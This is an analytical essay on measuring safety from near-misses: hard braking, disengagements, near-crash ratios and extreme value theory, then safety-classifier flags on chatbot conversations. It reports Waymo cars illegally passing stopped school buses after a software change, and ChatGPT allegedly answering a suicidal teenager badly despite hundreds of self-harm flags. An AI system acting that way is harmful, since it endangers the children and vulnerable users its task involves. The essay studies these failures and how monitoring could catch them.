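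One merge with a lot of hard braking and a high crash rate is weak evidence that braking predicts crashes. Li and colleagues label it as the Californian freeway segment with the highest crash rate, so they seem to have chosen it for its crashes and looked up the braking afterwards. The top 1% of segments for hard braking contains about 1,000, and this example does not show how many of the others are dangerous. The braking data also come from September 2025, after nearly all of the crashes. The study can therefore show that hard braking and crashes tend to occur on the same roads, for reasons that last for years, such as a badly designed merge. To test whether braking gives advance warning, researchers would have to measure it first and count the crashes that follow.

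### Dangerous roads and dangerous fleets

It would be easy to conclude from Google's study that a fleet which brakes hard more often will also crash more often. A simple example shows why this does not follow. Suppose two taxi fleets use the same two roads, with these rates per million miles:

| | Fleet A, hard stops | Fleet A, crashes | Fleet B, hard stops | Fleet B, crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
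| Quiet road | 10 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Difficult merge | 100 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Within each fleet, the road with more hard braking has more crashes, as in Google's data. But fleet B brakes hard twice as often as fleet A on both roads and crashes half as often, perhaps because its cars have automatic emergency braking. When such a system prevents a crash, it can add a hard stop to the record.

Arora and Li say that their results do not extend to the risk of driving behaviour independent of location, so the study does not justify ranking a city's taxi companies by hard stops per mile. They also say they aimed to find out whether frequent hard braking "causally links" to crashes, but their regression addresses only the frequency test.

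### Hard braking by automated vehicles

An automated vehicle can brake hard for reasons that are rare among human drivers. For example, it may stop because its perception system has misclassified a cloud of steam as an obstacle. Counting this stop as a near-miss with an obstacle would be a false alarm, but the braking can still endanger anyone following. The car's speed trace looks the same as if a child had run into the road, so a reviewer needs video to tell the two cases apart, including a rear view to judge the risk behind the car.

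A crash can also occur with no hard braking in an automated car's data, for example when another driver runs into the car while it is waiting at a junction or slowing gently. Even in the 100-Car study, where humans drove, the initial conflict was with the vehicle behind in 12 of the 69 fully analysed crashes.

European trials of automated shuttle buses show that a braking count is hard to interpret on its own. In *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis studied ten sites in the SHOW project, an EU programme that ran such shuttles in several cities. The vehicles recorded 4,820 decelerations above 3 m/s² over 1,796 site-days (one site-day is one day of operation at one site), an average of 2.7 per site-day. Site averages ranged from fewer than 0.1 a day in Linköping, Sweden, to more than 15 in Klagenfurt, Austria.

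Sekadakis and colleagues again used negative binomial regression, this time to model the number of hard stops. Each 1 km/h increase in average speed was associated with 34% more hard stops. After they adjusted for speed and for how much acceleration varied, Klagenfurt still had about 480 times as many hard stops as Linköping. They attribute such differences largely to local conditions, such as traffic and route design.

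But their model does not divide hard stops by distance driven, and it has no separate terms for the number of shuttles or their software version. Any of these could account for part of the difference between sites. The adjustment for varying acceleration is also partly circular, since hard braking makes acceleration vary. Most importantly, the analysis includes no crashes or injuries, so it cannot show whether Klagenfurt was more dangerous than Linköping. According to the paper, a hard stop can mean a tight encounter, a late detection or cautious programming.

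They nevertheless suggest that operators could build braking thresholds into the shuttles' control software. This could improve comfort, and it might improve safety if it made the shuttles slow down earlier. But it could also make hard braking useless as a safety signal. Suppose a developer caps braking at 2.9 m/s² to avoid recording hard stops. From 10 m/s, the shuttle needs 17 metres to stop, compared with 10 metres at 5 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the capped shuttle hits and injures them at about 20 km/h without recording a hard-braking event, while a shuttle braking at 5 m/s² stops in time but records one.

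### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a human takes over driving from an automated system, either because the system hands over control or because a safety driver intervenes. Companies that test with safety drivers can easily count disengagements, and the miles between them seem to indicate how well the software drives.

The number of disengagements depends heavily on the human drivers. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will have far more disengagements, and quite possibly fewer crashes, than a company with identical software that tells them to wait until a collision seems likely. Many takeovers also involve no danger, as when a driver takes the wheel to pull over for a break or to drive beyond the mapped area. When there was danger, someone still has to simulate what the software would have done without the takeover.

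The choice of roads can change the disengagement rate just as much, and a company can improve its rate by moving its tests to an empty suburb. Discouraging drivers from intervening also improves the rate, but makes the testing more dangerous. The rate is therefore close to useless for comparing companies, though individual disengagements are still worth reviewing because one may reveal a fault that nobody had thought of.

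A car with no one in the driver's seat has no disengagements of this kind. The nearest equivalent is a request for remote assistance, in which the car sends a question to a remote employee and continues to drive itself. The number of requests shows how often the software had low confidence, but it leaves out every error the software made with high confidence.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars made both kinds of mistake around school buses in Austin, Texas. State law requires drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign, because children may be crossing. A car that illegally passes the bus may not brake at all.

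In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo reports that the first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo says it found the event through "field monitoring" but does not describe the method, and it recognised only later that the event was the first of a series. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses.

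The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and needing to move. Because the software treated moving as the correct response, nothing would trigger braking or a request for help.

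Other people found the problem independently. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around the front of a stopped bus near children getting off. The news led Austin's school district to search its own recordings. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had reported nothing, but the video showed repeated violations.

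The district had that video because it was already fining human drivers. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The system follows much the same steps as the 100-Car study. Software saves clips of apparent violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide on the rest, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Unlike in that study, the trigger is a car passing an extended stop arm. Because the cameras are on the bus, detection does not depend on how hard the car brakes or what the car's software perceives.

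Austin ISD's 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and in one of these a student was still in the road. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have it. The delay cannot explain the violations in December and January, which came after Waymo had updated every car and formally recalled the old software.

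The case of 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked remote assistance whether it was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed. A count of assistance requests would have included this event but not distinguished it from other answered requests.

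Hard-braking data would not have helped in either the September or the January case, because the danger came when the car started moving again. If anything, the measure would make the safer car look worse, since a car that stops for every school bus brakes more often than one that drives past. Time-to-collision would register a danger only if a child were in the car's path. By the definitions used here, most of these events were violations, and the one with the student still in the road comes closest to a near-miss.

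The district's totals also don't show how Waymo compares with human drivers. By mid-January the district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars, out of more than 7,000 by all vehicles. The assistant police chief said that about 98% of those who received one citation in the first semester did not receive a second, but Waymo is not comparable to them because it is a single owner with many cars. A fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA requested that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with how Waymo had first learned of each incident.

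Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB later added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's remedy had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation normally requires that a camera record the violation or a police officer see it.

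## Estimating crashes from near-misses

A fleet operator who has counted 1,100 near-crashes has to work out how many crashes to expect. The simplest method divides the count by a fixed number. Other methods use a separate number for each type of encounter, or extrapolate from the near-crashes without using crash records.

### One ratio for everything

The best-known fixed ratio comes from H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer of the mid-20th century. He reported 29 minor injuries and 300 unsafe acts for every major injury. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top and call it Heinrich's triangle.

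If the ratio holds, a factory with 3,000 recorded unsafe acts should have about ten major injuries. Reducing the unsafe acts, which are much easier to find, might also prevent those injuries, but only if minor and major events have the same causes. In 1941 Heinrich wrote that the main causes were, in average cases, identical. But Knipling and af Wåhlberg point out in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that the 1980 edition of his book allowed that severe accidents might arise from different circumstances.

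Fixed ratios of near-misses to crashes remain popular, but they differ widely between sources. Motive, which sells dashboard cameras to truck fleets, counts seven near-collisions for every collision (Shchedrina, 2026, *Behavior, not miles, drives truck crash risk, Motive reports*). *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* lists 2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes from the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a larger American successor to the 100-Car study. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, cites a study of truck drivers in which only four of 2,197 "safety-critical events" were crashes. Guo and colleagues mention traffic simulations with about 20,000 conflicts per actual crash.

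| Data | Events without a crash, for each crash |
|---|---|
| SHRP 2 | 1.7 near-crashes |
| Motive's truck fleets | 7 near-collisions |
| 100-Car study | 11 near-crashes |
| Truck drivers | about 550 safety-critical events |
| Traffic simulations | about 20,000 conflicts |

Most of this spread probably comes from differing definitions. SHRP 2 counted light contacts as crashes, which lowers the ratio, while the simulations counted conflicts far milder than a near-crash, which raises it. A ratio from one dataset is therefore of little use with another unless both define events the same way.

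The more serious objection is that severe crashes often have different causes from minor ones. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3% of American crashes without injury, 8% of crashes with injury and 15% of fatal crashes. In an Australian study, 66% of fatal car crashes involved extreme or illegal behaviour, compared with 18% of the others. According to Knipling, head-on collisions with a car that had crossed the centre of the road made up 0.2% of large-truck crashes with only property damage and 17.7% of fatal ones. A haulage company could halve its crash count by training its drivers not to scrape other vehicles in car parks, without reducing the risk of these head-on collisions.

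Fred Manuele, a critic of Heinrich, gives similar examples from industry, where safety programmes reduced minor injuries far more than major ones. Another critic, Andrew Hale, thinks Heinrich may be right about some hazards but not others, and advises safety managers to assume that minor and major injuries have different causes until someone shows otherwise.

### A ratio for each type of encounter

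One response is to treat each type of near-crash separately. *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* (Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan, 2025) proposes a multiplier for each type of scenario, equal to the number of near-crashes that correspond to one severe crash of that type. In the SHRP 2 data, the multiplier was about 115 when a driver nearly hit the vehicle ahead and about 16 when a vehicle turned across another's path. Each turning near-crash therefore corresponded to about seven times as many severe crashes as a near-crash with the vehicle ahead.

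An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is one severe crash per 1,000 rear-end near-crashes and one per 50 near-crashes at intersections. A fleet then updates its software, and its near-crashes change as follows over the same number of miles:

| | Rear-end near-crashes | Intersection near-crashes | All near-crashes | Expected severe crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
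| After the update | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 |

The fleet has 45% fewer near-crashes, but its expected severe crashes have risen by 47%. The large fall in rear-end near-crashes removes less than one expected severe crash, while the extra 100 near-crashes at intersections add two. With the SHRP 2 multipliers, which differ less from each other, expected severe crashes would still rise, from 14.9 to 16.0, despite the fall in total near-crashes.

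Calculating a multiplier requires data on severe crashes, which researchers lack. If a study records 5,000 rear-end near-crashes and five severe crashes, the best estimate is one severe crash per 1,000 near-crashes. But with only five crashes, the 95% interval runs from about one per 3,100 to one per 430.

Scenario types may also be too broad. Guo and colleagues divided the 100-Car conflicts with the vehicle ahead by road surface and found one crash for every 42 near-crashes on dry roads, but one for every 7 on wet, icy or otherwise poor surfaces. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to Seattle would need new multipliers even if its mix of scenarios stayed the same. Researchers could calculate a multiplier for each combination of scenario and road surface, but each would be based on fewer crashes, and the two ratios above already depend on only eight and seven crashes respectively.

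Multipliers also come from past driving, usually by humans. To predict the effect of an automated system, Bärgman and colleagues assume that it prevents the same share of severe crashes as of near-crashes, but they warn that this may often be wrong and that a system could even reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose an automated car brakes early for everything it recognises. It will have few near-crashes, but many of those that remain will involve something it recognised late, when a severe crash is more likely. A multiplier from past driving would then make the car look safer than it is.

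### Extrapolating to a collision

Extreme value theory lets researchers estimate the chance of a crash without crash records. Statisticians developed it to estimate the chance of events more extreme than any they have observed, such as a flood higher than any on record. In road safety, researchers use it to estimate the chance that TTC falls to zero, based on how often it falls part of the way.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a version of extreme value theory that considers all events beyond a threshold. The method takes the lowest time to collision (TTC) in each encounter and keeps the encounters in which it fell below, for example, 1.5 seconds. Because the theory deals with unusually large values, the method negates each TTC so that the most dangerous encounters have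 the largest values. A TTC of 0.5 seconds becomes −0.5, which is greater than the threshold of −1.5, and a collision is at 0.

Let *y* be the amount by which an encounter passes the threshold, which is 1.5 minus its lowest TTC. If the threshold is extreme enough, the theory implies that the values of *y* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here G(y) is the share of conflicts that pass the threshold by no more than *y*. The scale σ indicates how far conflicts typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. Software chooses the values of σ and ξ that best fit the recorded conflicts. A collision occurs when *y* reaches 1.5, so the chance that a conflict ends in a crash is:

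crash probability = (1 + 1.5ξ ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−1.5/σ). Multiplying the crash probability by the number of conflicts in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

The answer is very sensitive to the shape. With a scale of 0.3 seconds, four similar values of ξ give these results:

| Shape ξ | Conflicts in which TTC falls below 1 second | Crash probability per conflict | Expected crashes per 10,000 conflicts |
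|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 16% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0 | 19% | 0.7% | 67 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 1.7% | 173 |

The four curves are similar where data are plentiful, with 13% to 21% of conflicts falling below one second. At zero, where there are no data, their estimates range from no crashes to 173. A negative shape parameter gives the distribution a limit that no value can pass. With a shape of −0.2, that limit is exactly at the collision, so that curve predicts no crashes.

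We can't tell from a small sample which curve is right. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + ξ) ÷ √n for *n* conflicts. With 100 conflicts and a true shape of 0, the standard error is 0.1, and the 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.2 includes the shape in every row of the table. A looser threshold would add more conflicts, but also ordinary driving, to which the theory may not apply.

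Extrapolation assumes that a crash is a near-miss that went a little further, and more data would not fix that assumption where it is wrong. It is reasonable for a driver who brakes half a second too late, but a driver who has fallen asleep does not brake at all, so the TTC keeps falling until it reaches zero. If such drivers cause a large share of the crashes on a road, a curve fitted to the near-misses of drivers who were awake will underestimate the number of crashes.

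In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson used extreme value statistics to look for this kind of mismatch in the 100-Car data. Using two different methods, Jonasson found a severe discrepancy between the near-crashes and the crashes in which a driver hit the vehicle ahead. TTC works best for these encounters, so the result is discouraging for more complicated ones. Jonasson concluded that the rear-end crashes in that study had little relevance for improving traffic safety, not that the near-crashes were useless.

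*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more pessimistic about surrogate measures. It accepts them for ranking how severe encounters are, but considers them unreliable for estimating absolute risk because many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the correlation between conflicts and crashes varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design.

### Comparing the estimates with recorded crashes

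Liu and colleagues tested their estimates on five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of weekday morning traffic at each junction, repeated it five times, and applied extreme value theory to the simulated conflicts rather than to filmed ones. They then compared the predicted number of crashes per year with the crashes between vehicles that police had recorded within 20 metres of each junction from 2021 to 2023.

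The accuracy of the predictions depended on how the simulated drivers behaved. One simulation used the Wiedemann model, a set of rules engineers designed to reproduce traffic flow. The other used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Conflicts from the learned model gave predictions consistent with the police records, but those from the rule-based model allowed no meaningful prediction. The researchers suggest that the Wiedemann model failed because they had left all its settings except traffic volume at their defaults.

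The crashes that the learned model's drivers had in the simulation gave poor predictions, even though the same model's conflicts gave good ones. The model's training data included many close calls but hardly any crashes, so it probably couldn't learn much about how drivers crash. This is evidence for extrapolation, because estimating the crash rate from realistic conflicts worked better than counting simulated crashes.

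This is still a lenient test. A junction with six crashes in three years averages two a year, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.7 to 4.4 a year, so two predictions that differ by a factor of six could both fit that record. The test also covered only five junctions of one type in one city, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on a motorway or for pedestrians.

Researchers have begun to apply extreme value theory to data from automated vehicles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), by Anis and colleagues, uses sensor data from Waymo's cars. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), the researchers calculated a form of TTC that also covers turning and crossing vehicles, and estimated how crash risk changed from moment to moment on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.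 Their hierarchical model gives each place its own curve but uses data from all the places to estimate it, which helps where a place has too few conflicts to fit a curve separately.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis and Zhou, 2025) extends the approach to a whole road corridor and adds close passes between vehicles and fixed parts of the road. This partly covers single-vehicle crashes, which TTC between two cars leaves out. Both papers use automated cars to observe traffic, so they estimate how dangerous the roads are, not whether the software driving those cars is safe. Road users whom the sensors miss still contribute nothing to the curve.

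Extrapolation has not replaced long test drives for judging the software. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals, including extreme value analysis, for reducing the test miles that driver-assistance and automated systems need. They found that every proposal had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing.

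### The dispute over near-crashes

All three methods assume that near-crashes contain information about crashes. Guo and colleagues examined this with the 100-Car data by checking whether crashes and near-crashes have the same risk factors. They calculated odds ratios, which compare how common a factor was before an event with how common it was in 17,344 randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. The driver was drowsy in 14 of the 69 crashes and in 599 of the ordinary moments, which gives an odds ratio of (14 ÷ 55) ÷ (599 ÷ 16,745), or 7.1. Guo and colleagues then repeated the calculation with the near-crashes added.

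| Risk factor | Odds ratio, crashes only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, crashes and near-crashes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy driver | 7.12 (3.94 to 12.87) | 4.32 (3.48 to 5.36) |
| Demanding distraction, such as dialling a phone | 5.58 (2.23 to 13.98) | 4.29 (3.11 to 5.91) |
| Road surface not dry | 3.11 (1.81 to 5.33) | 1.56 (1.28 to 1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89 to 3.63) | 1.12 (0.87 to 1.44) |
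| No full daylight | 1.40 (0.86 to 2.28) | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |

Adding near-crashes made every interval narrower and every odds ratio smaller. Guo and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable. If using near-crashes consistently underestimates the risk, a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least that dangerous.

The figures for wet and icy roads suggest a reason for the understatement. A slippery surface makes emergencies somewhat more common and also makes each one more likely to end in a crash, but near-crashes capture only the first effect. The same would be true of anything that weakens a driver's response, including drowsiness. Near-crash data can therefore be misleading about what causes crashes, even when they give precise estimates of what causes emergencies.

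Guo and colleagues also report that crashes and near-crashes rise and fall together. Each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with 23% more crashes. Across types of weather, near-crashes explained 99% of the variation in the number of crashes, but this is less informative than the comparison of drivers because most crashes and near-crashes happened in clear weather, when people do most of their driving.

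Ronald Knipling, a truck-safety researcher, accepts that near-misses can help identify drivers who are likely to crash. But he notes that a single habit such as speeding could explain most of that association, so it reveals little about what causes crashes in general. He compared how often each of 54 types of event triggered crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car study, and the correlation was only 0.18. For the type of conflict, the correlation between crashes and near-crashes was 0.44, while Knipling and af Wåhlberg give 0.96 between near-crashes and milder incidents, so near-crashes resemble the milder incidents far more than crashes on this measure.

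Knipling also argues that consequences define a crash, whereas researchers define near-misses by choosing which manoeuvres to record. One team studying truck drivers added 1,118 unintended lane departures to 1,075 other events to capture more fatigue. He objects that the team did not base that proportion on real crashes. If it had included half as many lane departures, the same driving would have produced a different list of dangers.

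Fatigue is his strongest example. Falling asleep was the immediate cause of 1 in 915 safety-critical events in one truck study, compared with 3.8% of truck involvements in a federal investigation of crashes with injuries or deaths. In another study, the risk of a safety-critical event was 1.9 times as high when truck drivers were less fatigued. A company relying on such counts might conclude that tired drivers are safer. Guo and colleagues found the opposite for drowsiness in the 100-Car data, perhaps because they analyzed only crashes and near-crashes, while the truck researchers counted a broader mix of events.

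Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Drivers in the 100-Car study failed to react in crashes much more often than in near-crashes. Guo and colleagues treat the reaction as the last step that separates a crash from a near-crash, not as part of the cause. Knipling replies that absent or faulty reactions, such as sleeping or failing to see a hazard, made up about 65% of the known driver errors behind serious truck crashes. If a missed reaction is a cause, the causal test fails for a large share of crashes.

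But some of Knipling's evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the 100-Car "crashes" were also trivial. Knipling and af Wåhlberg point out that single-vehicle events, including those involving parked cars and obstacles, made up 54% of those crashes and 8% of the near-crashes. Figures they cite from SHRP 2 suggest that light contacts account for much of this gap. In that study, running off the road made up 64% of the minor contacts but 12% of the 98 most severe crashes, while rear-end collisions made up 12% of the minor contacts and 54% of the most severe crashes. Near-crashes, half of which involve the vehicle ahead, may therefore resemble serious crashes more than they resemble minor contacts.

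As a remedy, Knipling proposes choosing a specific group of crashes, selecting near-misses that match it, and weighting them until the two groups have the same profile. For example, he considers hard braking a reasonable surrogate for rear-end collisions in traffic. To match the 100-Car crashes, single-vehicle near-crashes would each need a weight of about seven, and all others a weight of about one half. However, weighting cannot supply missing data. If only one of 915 events involves a sleeping driver, researchers still have only one such driver to study, even if they count that event as 35.

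Virginia Tech researchers revisited the question with more data in *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026). They rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand and compared the ratings with crashes at four levels of severity and with ordinary driving. They also used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to see which characteristics predicted severity. They conclude that near-crashes are a valid alternative for studying moderate- and high-severity events, but leave finding better surrogates for extreme crashes to future research.

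This supports separating near-crashes by severity, which Guo and colleagues had not done. It does not resolve Knipling's objection for the worst crashes, which more often involve speeding, alcohol and sleep. The re-evaluation examines how similar the events are and which factors they share, so it gives no ratio for converting a number of near-crashes into a number of crashes.

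## Safety-classifier flags on chatbot conversations

A chatbot operator has the text of every message, and safety classifiers use it to pick out risky messages, much as fleet software picks out hard stops from speed data.

### From message to flag

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled with categories such as self-harm or violence. It then gives each new message a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The message "I can't do this any more" might score 0.35 for self-harm, because it could come from someone in despair or from someone stuck on a maths problem. The system would flag it if the threshold were 0.3 but not if it were 0.5.

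When a conversation is flagged, the operator can have the system only log the flag, block the answer, or route the conversation to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company says apply safety guidelines more consistently. Each action can have its own threshold, set lower where a false alarm would do less harm.

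Human reviewers examine some flags. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that OpenAI uses automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, to look for violence and other misuse. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If OpenAI concludes that someone poses an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent to signs of acute distress, without sharing the conversation.

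Reviewers need to see the rest of the conversation because a single message can look harmless. A parent might ask when a school opens, but the same question is alarming after an hour of talk about shooting people. A classifier that scores one message at a time will miss this, while one that scores whole conversations might catch it but costs more to run.

### The user's words and the chatbot's answers

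A classifier can score the user's messages or the chatbot's replies. A flag on a user's message indicates a dangerous situation, such as a person planning suicide, but the chatbot may not have caused it and may be handling it well. A flag on a reply indicates that the chatbot failed, for example by encouraging the person to go through with it.

| | The chatbot answers well | The chatbot answers badly |
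|---|---|---|
| The user is in danger | Dangerous situation, handled | Near-miss, or harm if the answer contributes to an injury |
| The user is not in danger | Ordinary use | Violation or quality problem |

Counting flags on users' words gives the total for the top row, regardless of how the chatbot answered. This is like counting how often pedestrians step into the road without checking how often the car nearly hits them. The count rises if a chatbot gets better at helping people in distress and more of them turn to it. To find near-misses, an operator needs to look for exchanges in which both the user's words and the chatbot's answer were flagged.

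The flag on the answer is harder to build, because someone has to define a bad answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 answers. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from coin tosses, but it leaves many answers without an agreed label for a classifier to match. Anthropic faced a similar problem outside mental health when it used classifiers to study whether its chatbot Claude disempowers users.

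### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose that one message in 10,000 is truly dangerous. A classifier flags 95% of the dangerous messages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A million messages then give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

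Only 95 of about 5,095 flags are right, or 1.9%. This share is the classifier's precision. If *p* is the share of messages that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly one in 10,500. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

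A classifier's accuracy is also nearly meaningless when dangerous messages are this rare. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these messages correctly. Even a classifier that correctly sorted 99.8% of dangerous messages and 99.8% of harmless ones would have a precision of only about 5%.

For the same reason, a high score on one message is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. If half of a classifier's training data were dangerous, and a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of danger in those data, then that score multiplies the odds of danger by nine. In real traffic, where the odds start at one to 9,999, it raises them to about one to 1,100. If the user has already described a plan and the odds were one to nine, the same score raises them to even. A system that ignores the earlier conversation therefore loses most of the information that would make the flag useful.

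Operators can improve precision by checking flags in stages. Suppose a slower model re-examines the 5,095 flagged messages and keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 86 dangerous and 250 harmless messages remain, so roughly one in four is a true alarm, and human reviewers have 336 messages to read instead of 5,095. This works only if the two models make different mistakes, and both may wrongly flag a short story about a murder.

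Counting flagged users instead of flagged messages makes false positives a bigger problem unless the operator adjusts for how many messages each user sends. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, with users such as crime novelists and nurses getting many false flags and most users getting none.

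Showing a helpline number to 5,000 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but sending police to their homes would be a disaster. The raw number of flags is nearly useless for tracking danger over time. If dangerous messages doubled from 100 to 200 in a million, flags would rise by less than 2%. If an update to the classifier raised its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, flags would rise by about 20% with no change in danger. An operator could correct for this by having people check a random sample of flags. Measuring how many dangerous messages the classifier misses is harder, because a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 unflagged messages to find one.

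### OpenAI's estimates of prevalence

In a post on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of three kinds of trouble. No later estimate seems to have replaced these figures.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

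The two figures in the first row use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap too, because one person can show several signs.

ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users, so even small percentages represent many people. Each week, about 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, according to estimates in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These estimates are based on what people wrote and don't measure how many had a diagnosis or later came to harm.

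OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages, equals the one-in-10,000 rate in the worked example. The classifier in that example would flag 0.51% of messages, about fifty times the true rate, so OpenAI must have used a much more selective method or corrected its raw counts. In its post, OpenAI doesn't explain which it did or report the precision or sensitivity of its detection. The clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% doesn't measure either, because they were rating the chatbot's answers, not checking whether the system had identified the right users. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly and that future figures may not be comparable.

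In the same post, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut by 65% the rate at which answers fell short of the company's guidelines in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with the 15 August version. OpenAI doesn't say what the rate had been. If 1% of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer in a given week, that would be 12,000 people, while 0.1% would be 1,200.

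OpenAI gives absolute rates for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. But it chose those conversations because models tended to fail them, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats that error rates in such tests do not represent average traffic. These tests can show that one version handles hard cases better than another, which is useful before a release, but not how often the released version fails.

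### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The count therefore depends heavily on the threshold, though even a 90% cut-off would have left 23 flags on one teenager's account.

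They also allege that the flags grew more frequent, from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. A leading indicator should show such a rise, but heavier use could also produce one. By the parents' account, he was using ChatGPT far more, and the messages between him and the chatbot eventually exceeded 650 a day. At the invented false-positive rate of 0.5%, 650 harmless messages a day would produce about 23 false flags a week. The messages quoted in the complaint leave little doubt that many of the flags were right, but an automated rule that relied only on the weekly count would struggle to distinguish a suicidal user from one who sends many harmless messages.

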